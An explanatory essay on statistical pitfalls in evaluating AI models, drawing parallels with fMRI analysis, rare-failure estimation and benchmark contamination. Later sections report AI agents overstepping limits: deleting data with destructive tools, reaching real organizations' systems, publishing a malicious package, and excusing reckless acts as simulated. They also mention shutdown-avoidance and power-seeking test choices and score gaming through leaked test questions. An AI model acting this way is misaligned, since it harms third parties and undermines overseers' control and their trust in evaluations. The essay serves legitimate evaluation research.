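Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of question, and an evaluator scores it on 1,000 subsets of 20 items each. The model will usually get about 18 right in each subset. The chance of getting 13 or fewer right is 0.24%, so about two of the 1,000 subsets will score 65% or lower. If the evaluator reports the worst subset, the report will describe a serious weakness that doesn't exist.

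A stricter threshold prevents this but also hides real failures. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests, a subset has to score 50% or lower to be flagged. The table compares this correction with retesting suspicious subsets, if one subset has a true accuracy of 60%.

| Rule for reporting a subset | Expected false alarms | Chance of finding the real failure |
|---|---|---|
| 65% or lower on 20 items | 2.4 | 75% |
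| 50% or lower on 20 items | 0.007 | 24% |
| 65% or lower on 20 items, and again on 20 new ones | 0.006 | 56% |
| 60% or lower on ten of the items, and again on the other ten | 0.16 | 38% |

The second check in the third row needs only about 60 new items in total, because only about three subsets reach it. If the evaluator can't obtain new items, splitting the existing ones still removes most false alarms, but it halves the chance of finding the real failure compared with the first row.

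EvalTree checks its list of weak groups on separate test items. Without this check, the list would be less reliable, because Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of groups they test. They suggest choosing the accuracy threshold to allow for this.

### The dispute over voxels chosen for high correlations

*Circular selection* means choosing units by their results and then measuring the effect on the same data. It led to a public dispute among brain researchers in 2009. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues) questioned studies reporting correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. Neither measurement is reliable enough to make such values plausible. If two measurements have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, even a perfect underlying relationship should give a correlation of only about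 √(0.7 × 0.8), or 0.75.

Vul and colleagues surveyed researchers about 55 of their articles. More than half said they had calculated a correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels above a threshold, and reported the average correlation of only those. This average has to be high, because the researchers have removed all the low values. Suppose the true correlation is 0.25 in every voxel. In a study of 30 people, the roughly 2% of voxels that pass *p* < .001 will average about 0.6, but in a new group of people the same voxels would average about 0.25.

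In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied that the studies had established that a correlation existed in a single valid step, a search of the whole brain with a strict threshold, and that the average reported afterwards only described the result. They accepted that selection inflates such averages, but estimated from the critics' own data that the inflation was only about 0.12. They also disputed the assumptions behind the 0.75 limit.

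The two sides were partly answering different questions. A properly corrected search can show that an effect exists, but the estimated size of the effect in the selected voxels will still be too large on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by selecting voxels with one set of data and measuring the effect with another, as they do with a functional localizer.

The second set can't share the chance factors that could have produced the first result. Scanning the same 30 people again averages out some of the scanner noise, but any effect of who happened to take part remains. Asking a model the same 20 questions again shows whether it reliably fails on them, but not whether it fails on similar questions. For the same reason, OODSelect's result for chest X-rays may not hold for other patients.

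### Can people use the subsets?

Circular selection also misleads people who look at the output of a clustering algorithm. Suppose a program recognises trains in 900 of 1,000 snowy photographs. An algorithm that searches for errors might show an engineer 20 snowy photographs, 18 of them failures. The engineer would conclude that the program fails in snow, although it succeeds on 90% of the snowy photographs.

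Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such groups. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs containing the same kind of object, such as trains or broccoli, and marked the ones in which a program had missed the object. The students described the kinds of photographs on which they thought the program did badly, such as those of broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the program's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its average for that object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

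| How the photographs were chosen | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another clustering algorithm | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Domino clearly helped, but the difference between PlaneSpot and random errors was small enough to be due to chance. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong. A company that acted on a wrong description might spend months collecting photographs of snow for no benefit.

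Groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to show a real weakness. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues think the algorithms select a misleading share of errors within each group, as in the snow example. Three students looked at each group, and they all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from the algorithms.

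### Checking patterns before reporting them

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for this kind of check. The evaluator first lists yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and divides the items into two sets. In the first set, the evaluator compares the error rates with and without each property, then shuffles the yes and no labels among the items to see how large a difference can arise by chance. Properties whose differences stand out from the shuffled results are tested on the second set, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten percentage points.

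In a test with a known weakness, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables. Its error rate was 65% when getting from a project to the code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed this difference and five others, four of which also involved long chains of lookups. On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed none of the 48 properties tested.

An additional analysis of LongBench v2, one of these benchmarks, shows why the second set matters. Items with many names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the first set, but only 5 points lower in the second. Another search method produced a group on the same benchmark with an error rate of 93%, compared with about 50% for all questions. Nobody has confirmed that group on separate items.

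Finding no confirmed pattern is weak evidence that a model has no weakness. In simulations with the same set sizes (55 to 80 items), JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it about 80% of the time.

The shuffled properties also had no advantage over standard statistics. When Repantis and colleagues assigned the LongBench errors at random, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials. The rate was only 1.4% with a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms, followed by the same second check. Using more shuffled properties reduced JANUS's rate to 3.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from fixing the list in advance and holding some items back, which an evaluator can do without JANUS.

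### Borrowing strength from other subsets

Some subsets are too small to measure well on their own. An evaluator can combine a subset's score with information from the rest of the benchmark, which statisticians call *borrowing strength*. Suppose the true accuracies of the subsets vary around the overall accuracy with a standard deviation of *τ*, a single result has variance *σ*², and a subset has *n* items. A simple estimate of the subset's accuracy is

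*B* × (subset's score) + (1 − *B*) × (overall score), where *B* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

The weight *B* rises from near 0 for a small subset to near 1 for a large one. If the overall score is 90%, *σ*² is 0.09. With a *τ* of 3 percentage points, a subset of 20 items has a *B* of 1/6. If that subset scores 65%, its estimated accuracy is about 86%. Moving the estimates for small subsets toward the overall score in this way removes most of the false alarms from the search through 1,000 subsets.

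A real failure can disappear in the same way. If the model's true accuracy on one subset is 50% and it gets ten of the 20 items right, the estimate is 83%. With 200 items, *B* rises to 2/3 and the estimate falls to 63%, which is still too high. Estimating *τ* from the data, as evaluators usually have to, would help little, because one such failure among 1,000 subsets would raise it only from 3 points to about 3.3. The method assumes that subsets differ moderately, so it treats a very unusual result on a few items mostly as noise.

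*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more flexible version for groups that combine several attributes, such as age and sex. Its estimate for older women, for example, can draw on the results for all older people and all women. The method sets how much to borrow by estimating, from the data alone, which amount will give the smallest average error across groups, with larger groups weighted more heavily. It can also use results from other organizations that have tested the same model.

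On hospital records and census data, SureMap estimated group error rates more accurately than competing methods, with the largest gains for small groups. In another test, a program trained in California predicted people's incomes in 50 other US states and territories. Using a tenth of the data, plus results from the other places, SureMap typically had half the error of plain group averages. It was less accurate than those averages in only two of the 50 places.

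These comparisons average the error over groups, so they can hide a large error in one group. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards "less disparity" and could make a model look fairer than it is. They recommend looking at confidence intervals as well. An evaluator searching for a narrow failure should also keep the original scores, since an unusually low score may justify collecting more items even if the combined estimate looks normal.

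### When a real difference is not a fault

A difference that survives all these checks still doesn't always mean the model treats one subset badly. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that the best possible model can be more accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose a program predicts whether patients will return to hospital within a month. Low-risk patients return 5% of the time and high-risk patients 40%, and nothing else about them helps predict who will return. The most accurate prediction is that nobody returns, which is right for 95% of low-risk patients and 60% of high-risk ones.

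If 80% of one group and 20% of another are low-risk, the program's accuracy is 88% in the first group and 67% in the second. More data would not remove the 21-point gap, because the program already makes the best predictions possible. Making the two accuracies equal would require worse predictions for the first group.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest comparing each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. In this example, the evaluator would weight all patients so that 20% were low-risk, and the population's accuracy would also be 67%. The difference in risk would then fully explain the second group's result. In US census data, this kind of adjustment explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance coverage.

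The adjustment can also hide a real fault. Suppose a worse program guesses at random for high-risk patients and so is right for only 50% of them. Its accuracy is 86% in the first group and 59% in the second. After reweighting, the population's accuracy is again 59%, and the evaluator finds no unexplained difference, although the fault mostly affects the second group. If the data leave out some kinds of people, both the raw and adjusted comparisons may be invalid unless the evaluator can explain how those people came to be left out.

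Benchmark questions usually have one correct answer, so a perfect model could get 100% on every topic, but some topics are harder than others. GPT-4o mini's 49.1% on trigonometry might mean that the model is weak at trigonometry or that the questions are harder. To tell which, an evaluator could estimate the questions' difficulty from other models' results, as Keller and colleagues did.

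## Failures too rare to appear in the test

A search through subsets can only find failures that some test item has triggered. If a model gets all 50 of a benchmark's questions on children's doses wrong, the average dilutes the failure, but it still appears in the item results. If the benchmark has no such questions, splitting up the results won't reveal the failure. Adding them would improve the benchmark's *coverage* and reveal it.

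A failure can also stay hidden when the benchmark contains a question that can trigger it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to that question once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks it five times will almost certainly see five safe answers.

### What a clean test rules out

A test without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a model fails in a share *f* of all uses, and an evaluator tests it on *n* uses drawn at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes, so the evaluator can rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The limit is the rate at which

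(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes n trials without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.03%, so a service with ten million uses a day could still fail 3,000 times a day, though the true rate may be much lower or even zero. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million clean trials. A single failure among the 10,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.047%.

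The same formula gives the chance that a test misses a real problem. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, a test of 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of finding no failures, even though the service fails about 1,000 times a day.

### When the test differs from real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are random draws from real use. Suppose questions about children's doses make up 0.5% of real use, and the model gets 10% of them wrong and makes no other mistakes. It then fails in 0.05% of uses, or 5,000 times a day. A random sample of 10,000 uses would contain about 50 of these questions and would almost always reveal the problem. If a benchmark of the same size has only five of them, the model has a 59% chance of answering all five correctly. The evaluator would then report an upper limit of 0.03%, which is below the true rate. If the benchmark has none, the model will pass every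 item, and adding a million more items of the same kinds would lower the reported limit without changing the true failure rate.

The trials must also be independent. An evaluator who asks 1,000 questions ten times each has 10,000 answers, but if failures depend mainly on the question, the effective number of trials is closer to 1,000 and the limit is closer to 0.3%.

Finally, the evaluator has to recognise every failure. If the grading program notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

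### Testing risky requests more often

An evaluator who knows which requests are risky can test more of them, then correct for their share of real use. If requests of kind *i* make up a share *q*ᵢ of real use and the model fails on a share *f*ᵢ of them, the overall failure rate is the sum of *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ over all kinds. This is the same weighted sum as in a benchmark score, but with weights taken from real use. These weights don't depend on how many items of each kind the evaluator tests.

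Suppose a risky kind of request makes up 0.1% of real use and the model fails on 5% of these requests. These failures occur in 0.005% of all uses, or 500 times a day if there are 10 million uses a day. A random sample of 10,000 uses would include about ten risky requests and would show no failures on them 61% of the time. If the evaluator tests 5,000 risky requests and 5,000 ordinary ones, the risky half will contain about 250 failures. Multiplying the failure rate in that half by the 0.1% share of real use gives an estimate of 0.005% of all uses, with a standard error of only 0.0003 percentage points.

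The ordinary requests remain the larger source of uncertainty. Even if none of the 5,000 fails, the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 0.06%, twelve times the estimated overall rate of 0.005%. A single ordinary failure would raise that estimate to about 0.025%, because each ordinary item in the test represents 999 times as many real uses as a risky one. Oversampling risky requests therefore measures a known danger well, but it leaves fewer trials for finding unknown ones.

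The estimate also depends on knowing the shares. If risky requests make up 1% of real use instead of the assumed 0.1%, the estimate is ten times too low.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a version of this method in a September 2026 report. It looked for training episodes in which a model did something reckless, dishonest or risky and justified it on the grounds that the website or application was only simulated. It sampled episodes from related families of computer tasks, graded them and weighted the results by the total number of episodes in each family. The estimated rate for Claude Mythos 5 in these families fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. Across all of the model's training episodes, the rate was about 0.025%, because the behaviour was concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen.

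### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures can contain more information than the rule of three uses. Two requests may both have produced safe answers, even though one would produce a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a request's chance of producing a dangerous answer its *elicitation probability* in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure this probability for each test request and use the highest values to forecast the maximum across a much larger number of requests.

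Let *Q*(*n*) be the threshold such that only one request in *n* has an elicitation probability at or above it. The riskiest of *n* real requests should then have an elicitation probability of roughly *Q*(*n*). The forecast takes three steps.

1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each one, calculate the share of test requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares: ln(share) = *aψ* + *b*. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer requests reach higher scores.
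3. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*. This gives the score *ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and converting it back gives *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*))).

On this line, every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the logarithm of *Q*(*n*) by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 test requests, *Q*(100) is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and *Q*(1,000) is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be about −2.67 for 10,000 requests and −1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then have about a 1.7% chance of producing the behaviour, compared with about 0.01% for the riskiest request in the test.

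Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text, which they could calculate directly.

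The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time with 900 test requests and 90,000 real ones. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

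The average error hides some very bad forecasts. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

The method did better in a smaller test closer to practice. The researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average (0.17 powers of ten). In another test, they gave a model different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about actions like seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage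 points on average. A developer most needs a forecast when no instruction in the test has made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

The forecast is reliable only if the highest scores already follow the straight line that extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, predicts for many kinds of data. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a different sample of test requests can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, but a popular service receives billions of requests.

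Above all, the test requests have to resemble real ones, as with the rule of three. If the danger comes from a kind of request that the test doesn't include, the ten highest scores come from other requests, and the line can't be used to estimate that danger. People who try to misuse a model may also change their requests once they see what works.

### Destructive actions in agent tests

AI agents can do damage that a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test cannot, because they use tools that change files, databases and other services. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks with three attempts at each, or 54,000 runs. A task counted as solved only if all three attempts succeeded, and the models solved between 7% and 51% of the tasks. Some tasks also forbade actions such as deleting data or writing to the wrong place, and an attempt failed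 if the model took any of them.

Agents had access to a destructive tool that the task did not require in 8,496 runs, and they used such a tool in 75 runs (0.9%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.7% to 1.1%. But the runs cover only 118 tasks, each attempted three times by each of 24 models. Two badly designed or unusually tempting tasks could account for all 75 cases, so the rate on new tasks could be quite different.

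The success score can't reveal this behaviour, because an agent that deletes a database gets the same failing score as one that stops too early. The 75 runs are 0.14% of the total, so preventing this behaviour would have raised the average success rate of single attempts by at most 0.14 percentage points. The harm is very different, however, because the user can repeat an unfinished task but may be unable to recover deleted data.

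An agent's success rate can also improve while its rate of destructive actions gets worse. An agent that never acts completes no tasks and destroys nothing, while a more persistent agent might complete more tasks and cause more damage. Evaluators should therefore report destructive actions separately, as a share of the runs in which the agent had an opportunity to take one. Dividing by all 54,000 runs would dilute the rate by including tasks where the agent had no tool capable of destructive actions.

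### Seven runs and two denominators

It can be hard to tell how many runs offered an opportunity for failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In the incidents, the models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In six runs, models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, which accounted for four of the six runs, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

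Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

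Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower than the first. The models' behaviour was the same, but the second denominator includes a vast number of transcripts that offered no comparable opportunity. Even the first denominator includes runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did so or had a reason to attack something there.

The numerator is uncertain too. The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The search also counted only incidents above a severity threshold. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, including some in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.

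The count of seven also leaves out an incident in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyberattack safeguards included in Anthropic's generally available models. Because there were so few runs, the confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 35%, but even the lower end is thousands of times higher than one in 23,500. Each rate describes a model under particular conditions, and neither applies to ordinary use.

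Anthropic also recreated the incidents in simulation, with a task that the model could not complete within the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The simulation estimates *f*ᵢ in the weighted sum, but not *q*ᵢ, because Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 82% would mean about eight harmful runs a day if the conditions arose once in a million uses, and 820 if they arose once in 10,000.

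Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted the incidents. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope, so repeating the existing tests more often would probably not have helped. Anthropic has since added such an exercise.

### When to use the average and when the worst case

The right measure of risk depends on how failures cause harm. The table compares two invented models on the same million requests. One has a diffuse risk, with a one in 100,000 chance of failing on each request. The other has a concentrated risk, always failing on ten of the requests and never on the rest.

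| Measure | Diffuse risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Share of requests that fail more than half the time | 0% | 0.001% |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.995% | 100% |
| Chance of failure on the riskiest request | 0.001% | 100% |

Jones and colleagues forecast the measures in the last three rows. If *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of request *i*, the chance of at least one failure across *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This can be close to 100% even if no single request is particularly risky.

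The average is the right measure when failures happen by accident, do similar amounts of harm and can be corrected. If both models sort holiday photographs, each will misplace about ten in a million, and it hardly matters which ten. If some failures do more harm than others, an evaluator can multiply each failure rate by the harm that failure does, then add up the results.

The worst case matters more when someone is trying to make the model fail. An attacker who finds one of the ten bad requests can repeat and share it, and the second model will fail every time. The first model has no such request, but by the rule of three, an attacker who made 300,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of causing at least one failure.

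If even one failure would be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is the number to watch, and both models are unacceptable.

An average cost can also mislead when a single loss is too large to absorb. Suppose one fault costs €1 in 1% of uses, and another costs €100 million once in ten billion uses. Both cost one cent per use on average. At ten million uses a day, the first costs a steady €100,000 a day, which a company can budget for. The second occurs about once every three years on average, and a single occurrence may bankrupt the company. A test of 10,000 uses would measure the first fault well and almost certainly miss the second.

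But the worst case over every possible request is too strict a standard, because many requests have some tiny chance of producing a bad answer. Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to come up in practice. *Q*(*n*) avoids this by measuring how risky the worst request is likely to be among the *n* requests the developer expects, so it depends on the scale of the service.

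## Where the comparison between brain imaging and benchmarks breaks down

A benchmark without questions on children's doses can't reveal a model's failure on them. A brain scan has no such gap, because the scanner records a signal from every voxel. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* compares voxels to grains of rice, with about 150,000 in a typical brain. This difference and several others affect how far lessons from brain imaging apply to AI. Some make a benchmark average less trustworthy than a region's mean, and others make it more trustworthy.

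### A whole region and a sample of questions

fMRI has reasonably uniform sensitivity throughout the brain, according to *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging*. If part of a region responds strongly enough, some voxels will show it. The share of active units, *ε*, is also a physical fact, since a patch that fills 4% of the region contributes 4% of the voxels.

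In a benchmark, the designers determine that share. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and describes a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible ones. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. A convenient source can leave out a whole kind of question. For example, students take the mathematics competition AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark made of AIME problems won't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which is difficult for language models.

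A voxel map can rule out a strong response anywhere in the brain region, but a benchmark's per-question results can't rule out a strong effect on questions the designers left out. However, designers can add as many of those questions as they like, while brain researchers can't enlarge a small patch of tissue.

The contrast between brain imaging and benchmarks is weaker than it first appears, because a brain study also samples its inputs. The scan covers every voxel, but only during the tasks researchers choose. A region that responds only to music will look inactive in a study that uses only pictures.

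### Neighbours and clusters

Active voxels often lie next to each other, which helps researchers detect weak effects. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that two neighbouring voxels are less likely to both pass a threshold by chance than a single voxel is. A cluster test therefore looks for groups of adjoining above-threshold voxels that are larger than chance would produce.

Unlike points in a brain, benchmark questions have no physical positions. Errors on problems that mix units of measurement, for example, are close together if an evaluator groups questions by wording, but scattered if the evaluator uses a tree of skills like EvalTree's. Different embedding models also give different distances between questions, and none is as authoritative as physical distance in a brain. Narrow failures are therefore harder to find than patches of brain activity, because an evaluator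 has to define a subset or choose a measure of similarity first.

But physical distance doesn't solve every problem. *Cluster failure revisited* defends an earlier finding that common cluster tests give too many false positives. The likely reasons are that noise is correlated over long distances and that its smoothness varies across the brain. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, add that the tests' results depend heavily on the voxel size researchers choose when they resample scans to align different brains.

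Cluster tests also lose information about location. A significant cluster shows only that at least one of its voxels is active, as Andreella, Vesely and colleagues (2024) explain in *Selective inference for fMRI cluster-wise analysis, issues, and recommendations*, so a larger cluster locates the activity less precisely. Newer methods calculate a lower limit on the number of active voxels in a set. In one dataset, the method that Andreella and colleagues recommend showed with 95% confidence that at least 76% of the largest cluster was active, but for another cluster the lower limit was only 20%.

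These limits hold for any set of voxels, including one that the researcher picks after seeing the results. They don't require the voxels to be neighbours, so an evaluator could apply the same idea to benchmark items. Suppose the evaluator asks two versions of a model the same 900 questions many times and calculates a *p*-value for the change on each question. If the results are independent, the following statement holds for every whole number *u* at once, with at least 95% confidence:

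fewer than *u* of the unchanged questions have a *p*-value of 0.05*u*/900 or lower

For *u* = 5, the threshold is about 0.00028. If 25 of the 60 questions on medicine pass it, at most four of those 25 are unchanged, so at least 21 changed. This limit holds even if the evaluator chose medicine because it looked bad, but it applies only to these 60 questions, not to new questions on medicine.

### Continuous signals and right or wrong answers

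A voxel's signal can take any value, and neighbouring voxels share some of their noise. Benchmark results are usually simpler. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks at least partly use exact matching, which marks an answer as right or wrong. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the variance of one result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the noise from inconsistent answers *prediction noise* and the noise from the choice of questions *data noise*. For a single result on a randomly chosen question, the variances add up:

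total variance = variance of *p* across questions + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two models both score 50%. The first has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, so all its noise is prediction noise. The second always gets the same half of the questions right and the rest wrong, so all its noise is data noise. The total variance is 0.25 for both. If each model answers each question once, the results look alike, even though only the second model's weakness is concentrated in particular questions.

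Repeated answers distinguish the two models, and they are much easier to get from a model than from a person. Someone who repeats a task in a scanner remembers the first attempt, while a model can start afresh each time. Repeated answers can also greatly increase statistical power. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where two models that each solve about half must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference between their separate scores to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many answers lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

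Separately sampled answers also have mostly independent noise, so shared noise limits the precision of a benchmark average less than it limits that of a brain region's mean. A diffuse decline should therefore be easier to detect in a large benchmark than in a large brain region. The exception is a change that affects many items together, such as a new prompt format or a new rule for extracting answers, because adding more items doesn't remove the resulting shift.

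### Many people and one model

Brain researchers usually average over people as well as voxels. *Novel imaging technologies for genetic diagnoses in the inborn errors of metabolism* notes that they need many people because brains differ. Averaging over both can dilute an effect twice. If 4% of a region's voxels respond, and only in a quarter of the participants, the group's mean rises by 0.04 × 0.25, or 1% of the response in those voxels.

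A benchmark run usually tests one model, so its results aren't averaged across individuals the way a brain study's are averaged across people. Every copy of the model has the same weaknesses, so a question that always causes an error does so for every user. This makes it easier to establish a narrow failure in one model than a local brain response in a population. But the finding may not hold for the model's next version, whereas a good brain study supports conclusions about people outside the study.

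### A signal that may be absent and a level of performance

Imaging researchers typically test whether a region's mean response differs from zero. A benchmark has no such natural baseline, because nearly every model makes some mistakes. Evaluators want to know how many mistakes a model makes and how much they matter.

Some benchmark failures may come from faulty tasks rather than from the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of that benchmark, which has 500 programming tasks. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test required a function name that the task never mentioned. The faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, and the best models were then failing about 19% of it, so faulty tasks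 could have caused a large part of the remaining failures. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

Real mistakes also differ in how much harm they do, so a small failure may matter little or a great deal. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and, according to Anthropic, gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. An evaluator could weight such failures by price, but agreeing on weights for bad medical advice is much harder.

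### Models that developers build against the test

Developers change their models to improve benchmark scores, whereas people don't change their brains to improve a scan, although they may get better at a task with practice. Benchmarks can also dominate the behaviour of the whole field, as Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) points out.

The most direct way to raise a score is to train on the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for signs of this in four *base models*, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet turned into assistants. The researchers gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test with their correct answers, reproducing 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice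 test.

When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and ERNIE went from first to last among the four models. The adjustment is harsh, because the model could probably have answered some of these questions without seeing them beforehand. But two of the other models lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points, so a high score doesn't have to depend on leaked questions.

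Small changes to familiar tasks can also expose this problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test that alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. The success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the fall may be because the changes made the tasks harder, even for a model that had never seen the originals.

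Training on the test can hide a narrow failure more completely than averaging does. Suppose a model's training data included the benchmark's 50 questions on children's doses. The model answers all 50 correctly from memory but still gives wrong doses to parents who ask about other medicines. The failure is then missing from the item results as well as the average, so no search through subsets will find it, and the evaluator needs new questions.

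Developers can also raise a score by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates a developer who privately tests several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best. With 20 versions, the top score was about 50 points higher than without private testing. Part of such a gain can be luck, for the same reason that the most active voxel in a noisy scan tends to look more active than it is.

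Keeping the questions secret only partly solves the problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that models can overfit even a private test if its questions are too similar to public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that keeping questions private made little difference to whether a benchmark could still distinguish between the best models. But only four of the 60 had private questions, so this is weak evidence against secrecy.

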